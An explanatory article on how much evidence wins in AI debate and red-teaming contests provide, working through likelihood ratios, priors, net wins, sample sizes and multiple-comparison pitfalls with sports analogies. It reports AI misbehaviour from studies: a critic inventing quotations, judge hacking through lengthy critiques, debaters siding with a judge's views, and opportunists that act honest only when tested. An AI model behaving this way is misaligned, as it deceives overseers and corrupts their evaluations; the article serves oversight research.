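# How many contests are needed before a debate or adversarial win counts as evidence

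## What are debate and red-teaming contests, and what is a win taken to show?

Debate and red-teaming test artificial intelligence (AI) systems through contests. In a debate, two AI systems, or two people standing in for them, argue for different answers to a question, and a judge decides who won. In red-teaming, attackers try to make a system do something its developers have forbidden. Researchers use debate mainly when they cannot check a system's answers themselves, a problem known as scalable oversight. People treat the recorded outcome of a contest as evidence that an answer is true, or that a system is honest, strong or safe. How good that evidence is depends on which of these conclusions it is meant to support and how easily the contest could have ended the other way.

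*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) includes the transcript of a debate about a science fiction story called "The Avenger". The two human debaters had read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and some short quotations. The question was what a reader finally understands about the opening scene, in which a man named Robert has killed a man named Peter. Debater A answered that Robert, though logical, feels emotion over the killing, and quoted a line about a tear on the narrator's cheek. Debater B answered that cold logic had won Robert over completely, and quoted him saying that he does not comprehend hate, fear, joy or love. The judge began at even odds, read one speech from each side, found A's case weak, and ended the debate with 70% on B, although A was right.

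B won with a false answer. The win doesn't show whether B was honest, because the organisers had assigned the sides at random. B may have argued better, but each side spoke only once. Michael and colleagues present the case as an example of a judge who stopped too early, which happened in a quarter of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict. Even a judge whose confidence is accurate will be wrong in three out of ten verdicts given at 70% confidence.

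### The contest formats

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate as a way to train AI agents. Two agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, under an instruction such as to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so each learns to maximise its own chance of winning. Once the agents have learned from many verdicts, a user can ask for an answer and skip the debate.

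In most experiments, the organisers choose a question whose answer they know and assign one debater to argue for the true answer and the other for a false one. This lets them count how often the judge is right, but it also means that one debater argues for a false answer only because it was assigned.

In a proposer-critic debate, the players argue over a single answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one player solve a mathematics problem and a second player attack the solution. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's verdicts serve as the reward for training another.) A weaker AI judge then decided whether the final answer was correct. They asked the judge eight times per debate and split the reward by votes, so six votes for the solver gave the solver a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. *Debate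 Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a similar format to examine whether a weak judge produces better reward labels when it sees a critic's argument than when it sees the answer alone.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single advocate, the consultant, argues for one answer with no opponent, and the judge asks questions. The consultant's answer is wrong half of the time. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge could receive as much text per round as in a debate. They meant consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, where a person rates the output of a system that may know more than the person does and may not be telling the truth.

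One of their questions shows what an opponent can add. Judges had to decide why a Russian agent in the spy story "The Cool War" sells weapons to two Cubans. In the debate, the debater with the right answer (he wanted scapegoats) immediately quoted a line in which the Cubans complain that a Russian framed them. After three rounds, the judge was 99% sure of the right answer. In the consultancy, the consultant argued for the wrong answer over eleven turns, answered every question politely and never quoted that line. The judge suspected the consultant was holding back evidence, but chose the wrong answer anyway. This question was hand-picked, but judges were also more accurate over the whole set with human debate (84%) than with consultancy (74%).

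In red-teaming, people or AI models attack a system that, unlike a debater, does not argue its case. The system responds to each attempt, and somebody scores the response under a stated rule, such as whether it contained working instructions for a weapon. The share of attempts that succeed under that rule is the attack success rate. If the scoring is right, a success shows that the forbidden behaviour can happen, whereas a failure shows only that one attempt did not work.

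### Why honest argument should win

Irving and colleagues base their method on one claim, that in the debate game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Their example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. Each move raises a fact the judge had not thought of, and the exchange ends when one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The opponents pick out one line of argument by each looking for the weakest point in the other's case, and the judge relies on that line instead of surveying everything that could be said about Alaska and Bali.

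Their second example shows exactly how this works. Suppose Alice falsely claims that there are 80,000 primes below one million. The judge cannot count them, but Alice must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of those two numbers is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice must then split that half in the same way, and Bob points again. After about twenty halvings, they are arguing about whether a single number is prime. The judge can check that number, and so can reject Alice's original claim after a little addition and one test. In complexity theory terms, perfect debaters could settle any question in the class PSPACE (problems solvable with a modest amount of memory, however long the computation takes) before a judge who can only do quick checks.

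The argument makes the strong assumption that Bob can always find the lie. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original framework let the honest side simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which no real debater could do, and they construct protocols in which a polynomial number is enough. Bob may also face an obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) raises the concern that a debater who sincerely believes the false answer may argue for it as well as the opponent argues for the true one.

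Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting. Their small experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two agents saw the whole image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels to a judge, who saw only those pixels. With six pixels, the honest agent had a large advantage, winning 88.9% of the games, but it still lost about one in nine. By comparison, a judge given six random pixels was right 59.4% of the time.

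### Four claims that people rest on a win

A verdict, meaning a judge's decision on who won or whether an answer is correct, supports the claim that an answer is true only so far as such judges are right about such questions. The relevant evidence is therefore their record on similar questions with known answers. Even a good record has a limit, because the judge chooses only among the answers offered, which may all be wrong. In another debate from Michael and colleagues, the question asked for the specialties of two doctors in a story. In the text they are medicine and surgery, but neither of the two listed answers gave that pair. The judge picked the answer that the question writer had marked as correct, and the platform recorded a correct verdict.

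Winning a debate is not evidence that a debater tends to be honest if the organisers assign the sides. A debater who wins with the false answer has shown some skill at defending falsehoods. Judging its honesty requires seeing what it says when it is free to choose, over many questions, including some where lying would help it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe to use. It lists "the agent has become good at the debate game" as one claim and the step from good play to honesty as another, and each needs its own support. This caution is justified, because when Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution it was attacking, and the judge was easily swayed.

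A win can be taken to show that one contestant is stronger than another, whether or not the winner argued for the truth. Strength here means how often a contestant wins against given opponents when each side gets the true answer equally often. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* reports that training raised a debater's strength by 100 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. A trained debater should then beat an untrained one more often than not, regardless of who has the correct answer. Irving and colleagues write that an amateur can estimate which of two Go professionals is better by watching a single game, because "the winner is likely better". That is surely correct, but "likely" could mean any probability from 51% to 99%.

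The claim that a system resists attack is about attacks that nobody has tried yet. One successful attack refutes the claim that a system cannot be broken, but no single failed attack comes close to establishing it, and a hundred failures by the same attacker using the same trick may add little to the first. Showing that a system resists attack requires varied attempts by capable attackers and a scoring rule that does not overlook successes. The system's record in debates has almost no bearing on whether it resists attack.

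### The statistical vocabulary

*Judge accuracy* is the share of verdicts that favour the true answer, while *win rate* is the share of contests that a given contestant wins, rightly or wrongly. If a critic always wins and half of the solutions it attacks are correct, its win rate is 100% but judge accuracy is only 50%. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, with no word limit on critiques, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. Winning by exploiting such a weakness instead of by being right is called judge hacking.

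*Random error* varies from one repetition to the next and averages out. The judge in the "Cool War" debate at first overlooked that one debater had mentioned the weapons, leaned towards the wrong side, and apologised a round later. Another judge would probably not have made that mistake. *Systematic error* recurs in the same direction. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device, such as needless jargon, that the researchers had already seen sway at least one AI judge. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side with the device. Adding a thousand more judges of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of that shift but would not reduce it.

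Two contests are *independent* if the outcome of one does not help predict the outcome of the other, once the overall rates are known. Michael and colleagues note that their contests were not strictly independent. They drew several questions from the same story and held several debates on some questions, so one confusing story could spoil several verdicts.

A *confidence interval* is a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. A 95% interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared people's accuracy on the question they had seen debated with other people's accuracy on a related question. The difference was 0.8 points, with an interval from −15.0 to +13.3. They take this to suggest that the benefit of debate carries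 over to related questions. It may, but the interval is also consistent with a loss of ten points.

A *false positive* is a result that seems to show a difference where none exists. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of a false positive in each test, so twenty comparisons between identical debaters will produce, on average, one apparent winner.

*Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size when the difference is real. Carro and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed at least 200 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest difference that a given design would detect with a stated power.

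The study by Liu and colleagues shows why that number matters. They tested four devices, and each one alone shifted verdicts by 7 to 11 points, about as much as all four together, but none of the individual results was statistically significant. The minimum effect detectable with 80% power is roughly 1.4 times half the width of the 95% interval. The pooled interval ran from 2.9 to 14.2 points, so the minimum was about 8 points, just under the shift they found. For anchoring, which means planting an idea early so that it influences what follows, the interval ran from −2.4 to 20.4, so the minimum was about 16 points. That test would usually have missed a real shift of 9 points, so its nonsignificant result gives little reason to think that anchoring does not work.

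## How much evidence is a single win?

A win is evidence of honesty only if an honest debater was more likely to win the contest than a dishonest one would have been. Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, turns this into arithmetic. It is simplest in odds: odds of 3 to 1 on a claim mean a probability of 75%, and even odds mean 50%. For a debater who has just won, the rule is

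posterior odds of honesty = prior odds of honesty × P(win if honest) / P(win if dishonest)

where the prior odds hold before the contest and the posterior odds after it. Statisticians call the fraction the likelihood ratio. If honest debaters win 80% of such contests and dishonest ones win 40%, the ratio is 2, and a win moves even odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. "Honest" here means only that the debater defends the true answer in this one contest.

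### When a win is worthless

If honest and dishonest debaters both win 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a win is no evidence of honesty. If honest debaters win 30% of the time and dishonest ones 10%, the ratio is 3, so a win is evidence of honesty even though honest debaters usually lose. A high win rate alone therefore doesn't make a win strong evidence. The same holds for red-teaming. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that an attack that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models does not help distinguish them.

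Judge accuracy can mislead in the same way. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a hypothetical scheme called OpenTrust, in which an AI system picks an answer and the judge always believes it. In the paper's test on a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to defend and chose the correct one more than 90% of the time, so a judge who believed everything would have been right just as often. But that judge would also have believed every false answer, so both probabilities in the fraction are 100% and the ratio is 1. All of the judge's accuracy comes from the model's tendency to answer correctly.

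Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore score a scheme by how much better an agent does when it argues for the truth, and OpenTrust scores zero on this measure. In a scheme where the judge gives a truthful agent's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying agent's answer 0.6, the score is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. If those probabilities matched how often each agent wins, the likelihood ratio of a win would be 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, and the score would be its logarithm.

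### From judge accuracy to net wins

Suppose that exactly one of the two debaters defends the true answer, and that the judge is right with probability *a*, whichever debater that is. The debater with the true answer then wins with probability *a* and the other wins with probability 1 − *a*, so the likelihood ratio of a win is *a*/(1 − *a*).

In experiments by Carro and colleagues, human judges chose the true statement 57.6% of the time after reading a debate. At that accuracy, a win has a likelihood ratio of 0.576/0.424, or 1.36, which is very weak evidence. If the judge is right 85% of the time, the ratio is 5.7.

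More debates on the same question add evidence by multiplication, provided the verdicts are independent once the truth is fixed. Each win multiplies the odds by *a*/(1 − *a*) and each loss divides them by the same amount, so a win and a loss cancel. What remains is the number of *net wins*, meaning wins minus losses:

likelihood ratio of the whole record = (*a*/(1 − *a*))^(wins − losses)

A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. Starting from even odds, the number of net wins needed is log(19) divided by log(*a*/(1 − *a*)), rounded up. This gives 10 net wins for the 57.6% judge (rounded up from 9.6) and 2 for the 85% judge (rounded up from 1.7). If the organisers continue until one side leads by the required margin, they will need about 60 debates on average with the 57.6% judge and about 3 with the 85% judge. The gap in total debates is wider than the gap in net wins because the less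 accurate judge's verdicts cancel one another more often.

List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, traces this rule to Condorcet's eighteenth-century work on juries. He shows that a 12 to 0 vote for guilt is weaker evidence than a 507 to 493 vote, because the first margin is 12 and the second is 14. If each juror is right 57.6% of the time and the prior odds are even, the probabilities of guilt are 97.5% and 98.6% respectively.

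This is correct given the assumptions, but nobody should convict on a vote of 507 to 493. A thousand independent jurors with 57.6% accuracy would split about 576 to 424 on average, and so close a vote would be very unlikely. The jurors are much more likely to be less accurate than that on this particular case. If their accuracy here is really 50.7%, a margin of 14 has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. Net wins are a safe summary when the judge's accuracy on similar questions is well established, and a close split over many debates is a reason to doubt the accuracy estimate. If judges share a blind spot, their votes are not independent, and ten wins may be little more evidence than one.

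The margin rule also requires what List calls symmetrical competence, meaning that the judge is equally accurate whichever side is right. Real judges often aren't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives error rates for a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 judged the stronger Opus 4.6's answers to abstract grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Those rates correspond to 72 right answers and 47 wrong ones. After a debate with a critic, the judge endorsed 71 of the right answers (99%) and 22 of the wrong ones (47%), so an endorsement has a likelihood ratio of only 2.1.

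The judge was right in 81% of these cases, so the formula *a*/(1 − *a*) would give a ratio of 4.2. That is too high for an endorsement and much too low for a rejection, which is far stronger evidence from such a judge. The judge rejected 25 of the 47 wrong answers and only one of the 72 right ones, so a rejection multiplies the odds that the answer is wrong by about 38, though this figure is rough because it rests on a single mistaken rejection.

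The same calculation gives a better measure of what a critic adds. When Gemini 3 Flash judged answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro, adding a critic raised the judge's accuracy from 81% to 92% and the likelihood ratio of an endorsement from 2.0 to 4.5.

### The effect of the prior

When organisers decide by coin toss which side argues for the true answer, the prior odds are even, but outside an experiment they may be far from even. Suppose an AI system reports security flaws in a body of code, a second system disputes each report, and only 5% of the reports are true. Out of 1,000 reports, 50 are true and 950 are false. A judge who is right 85% of the time will rule in favour of about 42 true reports and about 142 false ones, so only 23% of the winning reports are true.

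A prior probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. One win multiplies those odds by 5.7, giving 5.7 to 19, or about 23%. With the 57.6% judge, one win raises the probability from 5% to 6.7%. The table applies the same formula to other judges.

| Judge accuracy | Likelihood ratio of a win | Probability after one win, starting from 5% | Net wins to reach 95% from even odds | Net wins to reach 95% from 5% |
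|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57.6% | 1.36 | 6.7% | 10 | 20 |
| 70% | 2.33 | 11% | 4 | 7 |
| 85% | 5.67 | 23% | 2 | 4 |
| 95% | 19 | 50% | 1 | 2 |

If a claim has a 5% chance of being true, one win before a judge who is right 95% of the time raises that chance only to 50%. Condorcet's formula left out the prior probability, which amounts to assuming even odds, and List's main correction was to add it. People make Condorcet's assumption whenever they treat a judge's accuracy as the probability that the winning answer is true.

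A judge's probability may be more informative than a bare verdict, but it needs checking against the judge's past accuracy. In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time. Their stated confidence implies a likelihood ratio of at least 19, but their accuracy supports a ratio of about 7. If the judge has already accounted for how rare true claims are, multiplying the reported odds by the prior would count that rarity twice.

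The 95% threshold is also arbitrary. Kaur derives the required evidence from the harm each kind of mistake does, and the same reasoning applies to debate. If accepting a false claim does 100 times as much harm as rejecting a true one, the odds that a claim is true should reach 100 to 1 before anyone accepts it. Starting from even odds, that takes 3 net wins with the 85% accurate judge and 16 with the 57.6% accurate judge.

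### From a true answer to an honest debater

So far the hypothesis has been about one answer, but AI developers usually want to know whether the debater is honest in general. Wins are much weaker evidence of general honesty, because a dishonest debater can tell the truth whenever the truth is likely to win.

When debaters can choose their side, a truthful one always defends the answer it believes, and an opportunist defends whichever answer the judge is more likely to accept. On questions where the true answer wins 85% of the time, both defend it and win at that rate. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so even a thousand wins on such questions would not change the odds that a debater is truthful.

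On hard questions where a common misconception misleads the judge, the true answer might win only 30% of the time. The truthful debater then wins 30% of contests, while the opportunist argues for the false answer and wins 70%. A win on these questions is therefore evidence against honesty, since it multiplies the odds that the debater is honest by 0.43, while a loss multiplies them by 2.3.

The choice of side is more informative than the result. Suppose that on these questions the truthful debater defends the true answer 95% of the time, because it sometimes makes mistakes, and the opportunist does so 10% of the time, because it sometimes misreads the judge. Each defence of the true answer then has a likelihood ratio of 9.5, and two of them move even odds to about 90 to 1 in favour of the debater being truthful. For such a test, both the examiners and the debater must know the answer. The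 debater must also see that a lie would win, be free to choose its side, and be unaware that it is being tested. An opportunist that recognises the test can defend the truth throughout, and its record will look the same as an honest debater's.

Suitable questions are hard to find. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe their search for them at OpenAI in 2019. They wanted questions that debaters could answer reliably but that smart, attentive judges often got wrong, and they settled on puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. One asks whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts (it doesn't). They assigned the sides because they were testing debate formats, not the debaters' character. An honesty test could use the same kind of question but let the debater choose a side.

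Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, let debaters choose which side to defend. They first asked four language models for their views on moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion, and kept the 145 questions on which every model gave consistent answers when the wording changed. They then described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's view and asked the model which side it preferred. For instance, a model that put duty above revenge might face a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. The models often switched to the judge's side, but they rarely switched when the researchers gave no description of the judge.

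This is the right kind of contest, because arguing sincerely can hurt a model's chances of winning. The result is still weak evidence of dishonesty. The instructions told each model that its goal was to convince the judge and win the game, and a school debater who picked the easier side under those rules would not be lying. The questions also had no agreed right answers. The experiment does show that these models' choice of side depended on the audience, so their wins before a sympathetic judge would be little evidence of what they believed.

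Buhl and colleagues try to infer honesty from the debaters' incentives rather than from a count of wins. They argue that if the rules make honest answers the best strategy, and training has brought both debaters close to their best strategies, the system will give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases. The argument also assumes that the human judgments used in training reward correct answers reliably enough, that neither side can win with an obfuscated argument, and that the model has not avoided trying certain winning strategies to stop training from reinforcing them. Because the model might still behave differently once in use, they propose to keep training it. They wrote in 2025 that nobody could yet make a strong argument of this kind.

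### Finding out how often liars win

All of these calculations need a value for P(win if dishonest), which people rarely have because a model's lies come unlabelled and debate is meant for questions whose answers the judge cannot check. Without that value, someone who wants to be impressed by a win can assume that dishonest debaters seldom win, and a sceptic can assume that they win as often as honest ones.

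The best reply is to count how often debaters assigned the false side win on questions with known answers. Michael and colleagues found that judges were 84% accurate in 154 human debates, so the false side won 16% of the time and a win has a likelihood ratio of 5.3. The 95% confidence interval for judge accuracy runs from about 78% to 90%, so the ratio could be anywhere from 3.6 to 8.8.

A larger difficulty is that a win is weaker evidence when the contestant is better at deceiving the judge. In the consultancies that Michael and colleagues ran, dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. When GPT-4 argued for the true answer, judges accepted it 74% of the time, so a win for GPT-4 had a likelihood ratio of 5.7. For the human consultants, the ratio was roughly 2.2 if they argued equally often for true and false answers.

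That advantage won't last as models improve. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports a quiz experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than people with a financial incentive to persuade, whether it argued for correct or incorrect answers. Greater persuasive skill raises both probabilities in the fraction, so it need not raise the ratio. Training can lower the ratio. When Kenton and colleagues trained a solver with no critic, the judge's approval rose, but its verdicts became a worse guide to which solutions were correct. A measured ratio therefore applies to the model tested, and experimenters should measure it again after further training.

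A model assigned to argue for a false answer is following instructions, so it may not be a good stand-in for a real liar. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether the examples used to test deception detectors involve strategic deception. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues concede that their benchmark depends on current models simulating dishonesty reasonably well. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their dishonest debaters may have missed the best strategies or given up too easily.

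These doubts are good reasons to look for stronger liars, as Barnes and colleagues did. Whenever a debate format seemed to work, they planned to test it with harder questions, more debates and bounties for anyone who could break it. In their early debates, dishonest players avoided awkward questions by pretending not to understand them and asking their own. Until such a search is finished, it is safer to assume that liars can win more often than observed. If a better liar could win 30% of debates instead of 16%, the likelihood ratio of a win would fall from 5.3 to 2.3, and reaching 95% probability from even odds would take 4 net wins instead of 2.

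## How many contests does it take to show that one side is better?

One side is better than another if it would win more than half of their contests in the long run. Testing for this does not require an estimate of how often liars win. The calculations assume that every contest has a winner, that neither side gets the easier assignments, and that the contests are independent.

### Unbeaten runs

A contestant that has won its only contest may still be very weak. If its true win rate were 5%, it would win a single contest one time in twenty, so at 95% confidence one win rules out only win rates below 5%. For *n* straight wins, this lower bound is the win rate *p* at which so long a run has a 5% chance of happening:

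*p*^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

Two straight wins put the bound at 22%, three at 37%, four at 47% and five at 55%. A side with no losses therefore needs at least five wins to put the bound above 50%. Ten straight wins raise it only to 74%.

The probability of a false positive gives the same answer. If the sides are equal, a side named beforehand wins five contests in a row with probability 1/32 (3.1%), which is below the conventional 5% limit, and four in a row with probability 1/16 (6.3%). This is a one-sided test because it checks only whether the named side is better. A tester who would also have announced that the other side was better must count runs in both directions. That doubles the probability for five wins to 6.3%, so a two-sided test takes six wins (3.1%). Anyone who picks the side after seeing the results should use the two-sided figure.

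The number of contests needed rises quickly with each loss. In a one-sided test, a side that has lost once must win seven of eight contests, and a side that has lost twice must win nine of eleven.

### The sample size for a given edge

Most real differences are too small for the better side to win every contest, and the tester has to choose the number of contests in advance. If the sides are equal, the share of *n* contests that one side wins averages 0.5, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.5/√*n*. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the tester concludes that a side is better when its share is more than 1.96 standard deviations above one half, or 0.5 + 1.96 × 0.5/√*n*.

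Now suppose that the side's true win rate is *p*. Its share then averages *p*, with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*))/√*n*. The share will clear the threshold 80% of the time if the threshold lies 0.842 of these standard deviations below *p*. Setting the two expressions for the threshold equal and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5))²

For 90% power, 1.282 replaces 0.842. For a one-sided test, 1.645 replaces 1.96.

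| True win rate | Two-sided 5%, 80% power | Two-sided 5%, 90% power | One-sided 5%, 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | about 19,600 | about 26,300 | about 15,500 |
| 55% | 783 | 1,047 | 617 |
| 60% | 194 | 259 | 153 |
| 70% | 47 | 62 | 37 |
| 80% | 20 | 25 | 15 |
| 90% | 10 | 12 | 8 |

The edge, *p* − 0.5, affects the number of contests needed far more than the choice of column does. Random error in the share shrinks with the square root of the number of contests, so halving the error takes four times as many contests. Detecting half the edge requires half the error, which is why the number rises from 194 to 783 when the edge falls from 10 points to 5. For quick estimates, 2 divided by the square of the edge is close enough, so an edge of 0.1 gives 200.

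The formula approximates the distribution of wins with a normal curve, which is inaccurate for very few contests. With 10 contests, a two-sided test requires at least nine wins, and a side with a 90% win rate wins that many only 74% of the time. An exact calculation gives 12 contests as the minimum for 80% power.

Running too few contests usually leads to no conclusion. If the true win rate is 60% and the tester runs 50 contests, significance requires 33 wins, and the better side gets that many only 24% of the time. The other 76% of the time, the tester will find no significant difference even though one side is better.

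### How often the better side wins a short series

A best-of-seven series ends when one side has won four games. Cook (2018), in *probability winning world series*, derives the chance of winning one by adding the probabilities of winning in four, five, six and seven games. If a team wins each game with probability *p* and loses it with probability *q* = 1 − *p*, it wins in four games with probability *p*⁴. To win in five, it must lose exactly one of the first four games and win the fifth, which has probability 4*p*⁴*q*. The same reasoning gives 10*p*⁴*q*² for six games and 20*p*⁴*q*³ for seven. With *p* = 0.6, the four terms add up to 0.71, so the weaker team wins the series 29% of the time. Reducing this to 5% would take a best-of-67 series.

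The statistician Frederick Mosteller asked in 1952 how often the better team wins the World Series, baseball's best-of-seven final. He could not observe which team was better, but he could infer the typical edge from how many games the losers won. The Harvard Crimson's *Yankees Will Win World Series Soon After Middle of Sixth Game* (1957) gives the losers' average number of wins as 4*pq*(1 + 2*pq* + 5*p*²*q*²), where *p* and *q* are the two teams' chances of winning each game. Equal teams would give an average of 1.81, but the actual average was 1.55, which corresponds to a better team that wins about 65% of games. Such a team wins the series 80% of the time. Mosteller's abstract, as quoted by a poster on the forum North Side Baseball, gives the same figure. The Crimson used the method to predict that the Yankees would beat the Braves in the sixth game, but the Braves won the series in seven.

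Later data suggest a smaller edge. Baseball Prospectus' *flu like symptoms the world series of coin flipping* finds that giving the better team a 58.3% chance of winning each game best fits the lengths of best-of-seven series since 1969. At that rate, the better team wins 68% of series.

The assumption of a constant win probability is doubtful. *Conditional probability and the length of a championship series in baseball, basketball* points out that under any constant probability, at most 31% of series would last seven games on average, whereas 39% of World Series from 1923 to 2018 did. The team with the better season record won only about 51% of those World Series, compared with 73% of basketball finals and 77% of hockey finals. The baseball figure suggests that the World Series is a poor test of which team is better, but it comes from fewer than a hundred series, and its 95% interval runs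 from roughly 41% to 61%. A season record is also an imperfect measure of a team's quality.

Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017), in *How often does the best team win*, used betting odds from about a decade of games because two teams meet too rarely for their results to reveal their strengths. They checked that the odds matched how often home teams won, and estimated how often the better of two randomly chosen teams would win at a neutral site. The median was 67% in professional basketball, 64% in American football, 57% in ice hockey and 56% in baseball. By the formula above, establishing the better team from wins alone would take about 66 games at the basketball rate and 543 at the baseball rate. Lopez and colleagues calculate that baseball playoff series would have to last about 75 games to favour the stronger teams as reliably as basketball's do.

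### Leagues and knockouts

Finding the best of many contestants is harder than comparing two. In *Randomness in Competitions*, Ben-Naim, Hengartner and colleagues (2012) simulated American sports leagues, assuming that the weaker team wins a fixed share of games taken from historical results (44% in baseball). The best team finished with the best record only 31% of the time in baseball, 30% in American football, 32% in hockey and 45% in basketball. Baseball's 162-game season identified the best team only about as often as football's 16-game season because single baseball games are much less predictable.

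The number of games needed also grows steeply with the number of teams, as Ben-Naim and Hengartner (2007) explain in *How to Choose a Champion*. If *N* teams play random opponents, the gap in win rate between neighbours in the ranking shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*. The number of games needed to detect a gap rises with the inverse square of its size, so each team must play on the order of *N*² games, and the whole league on the order of *N*³. Doubling the number of teams therefore multiplies the games by eight.

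They propose a preliminary round to eliminate most of the teams, followed by a long league among the survivors. The number of games needed then grows as *N*^1.8 rather than *N*³, where *N* is the number of teams. In their simulations, the best team won 70% of the time, as it did in the full league, and even with ten teams the shorter schedule used less than a tenth of the games. A developer with many versions of a debater could do the same, discarding the weak ones after a few contests and using most of the contests to compare the close rivals.

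Their model unrealistically treats an upset as equally likely whether the two teams are adjacent in the ranking or at opposite ends of it. Chetrite, Diel and Lerasle (2015), in *The number of potential winners in Bradley-Terry model in random environment*, let the odds depend on the players' strengths and had everyone play everyone once. If strength has no upper limit, and under some mild further conditions, the best player becomes almost certain to finish first as the field grows. If strength has a ceiling and enough players are close to it, someone else becomes almost certain to finish first, because a larger field has more rivals of nearly equal strength who could overtake the best player by luck.

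Knockouts use the fewest games and are the least reliable. In a 16-team knockout where every game has a 40% chance of an upset, the best team wins all four of its games with probability 0.6⁴, or 13%. The worst team wins with probability 0.4⁴, or 2.6%.

### Choosing the winner after the event

In a knockout among 64 equal players, one player is certain to win six in a row, so the champion's perfect record is no evidence that the players differ. The same record would count as significant for a player named beforehand, who would have only a 1/64 chance of achieving it if the players were equal.

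The same thing happens without a tournament. Suppose a developer trains 64 versions of a debater, all exactly as strong as the old one, and each plays the old one six times. The chance that at least one version wins all six is 1 − (63/64)^64, or 63.5%. The developer can fix this by running fresh contests between the selected version and the old one, and not counting the six wins that led to its selection.

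A tester who draws conclusions from many comparisons can make each test stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk of a false positive by the number of tests, so each of twenty tests has to meet a threshold of 0.25% instead of 5%. This less than doubles the number of contests needed to detect a 60% win rate with 80% power, from 194 to 371 per comparison.

The study of championship series that disputes the constant win probability shows why the correction matters. It lists how often the leading team won the next game in six situations in each of three sports, for a total of 18 figures. Perhaps the most striking, according to the study, is that World Series teams leading three games to two won the sixth game only 20 times out of 57 (35%). If both teams were equally likely to win, a result at least this far from one half would have a probability of about 3%. With 18 figures,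 however, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.28%, so the result is unremarkable.

Selection also inflates reported differences. Suppose one debater truly wins 55% of contests against another, and many research groups each run 20 contests. A two-sided test requires 15 wins, so every group that finds the debater significantly better will have seen a win rate of at least 75%. These groups will report 77% on average, an edge of 27 points when the real edge is 5. About one in ten significant results will wrongly favor the weaker debater. Small studies exaggerate more than large ones because, with few contests, a small real difference reaches significance only when luck enlarges it.

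Developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, see this effect in their records. They test each proposed change by playing the new version against the old one and estimating the gain in Elo points. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* warns that the estimates for changes that pass are biased, and that the program's total measured gain is typically less than the sum of the gains credited to individual changes. It also advises against more than four or five attempts at the same idea. If a worthless idea has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt, it has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts.

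### Stopping as soon as the result looks good

Checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they are favourable can also manufacture significance. In a one-sided test between equal sides, a tester might look after five contests and stop if the named side has won all five, which has a probability of 3.1%. Otherwise the tester continues to eight contests and stops if the side has won at least seven, and then to eleven, where nine wins are enough. Each look on its own has a false-positive risk below 4%, but the chance that at least one gives a false positive is 129/2048, or 6.3%. With larger samples and two-sided tests at the 5% level, five evenly spaced looks raise the risk to about 14% and ten looks to about 19%. If there is no limit on the number of looks, a significant difference will eventually appear even between equal sides.

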